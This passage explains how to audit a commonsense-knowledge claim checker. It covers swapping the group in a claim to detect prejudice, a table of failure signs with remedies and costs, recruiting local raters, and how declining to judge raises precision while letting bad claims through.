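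A simple check for prejudice is to swap the group and score the claim again. If "The lawyer hid the letter because he was dishonest" scores much higher than the same sentence about a teacher, the profession is affecting the verdict. Sometimes the profession should matter, since a doctor at an accident will probably do different things from a bystander, so a person has to decide whether the difference is fair.

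### Signs, remedies and costs

| Problem | Sign | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context reverses the inference | The question has a detail that the triple lacks, and the score ignores it | Add the detail to the query, or ask a general model that reads the whole question | An extra model call, and often no human-written entry to show |
| The answer is unusual but right | The score is low, but a reader can't say why the suggestion would fail | Ask whether it could work | More bad suggestions pass |
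| The graph reflects another culture | The question mentions a place, ceremony or custom, or local readers disagree with the verdict | Use a graph for that population, or ask people from it | Few such graphs exist, and local raters take time to recruit |
| The claim depends on personality | The question describes the person's character, or inferences vary widely between types | Put the description in the query, or report that it depends | Extra queries, and a risk of caricature |
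| The entry is prejudiced | Changing the group changes the score | Replace the group with "someone", and have a person review cases where the group matters | Some relevant information is lost |
| The entry is simply wrong | One odd-looking entry is the only support | Require a second entry, or have a person read it | Fewer claims get a verdict |

Asking local people can be quick. Tonga and colleagues' evaluators needed about three hours on average for their task, with samples of 220 to 451 entries per graph. But two people can't represent a whole country, and customs differ between regions.

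If none of these remedies is available, the checker should decline to give a verdict. Hwang and colleagues gave their human raters this option for concepts too unfamiliar to judge.

Declining to judge claims can also let bad ones through. Suppose a checker flags 100 claims, and 60 of them are bad. If it instead declines to judge 30 of the 100, including 10 bad ones, its precision rises from 60% to 71% (50 of 70). But those 10 bad claims reach the reader unless a person reviews them, so the developer should always report the number of declined claims next to the precision.
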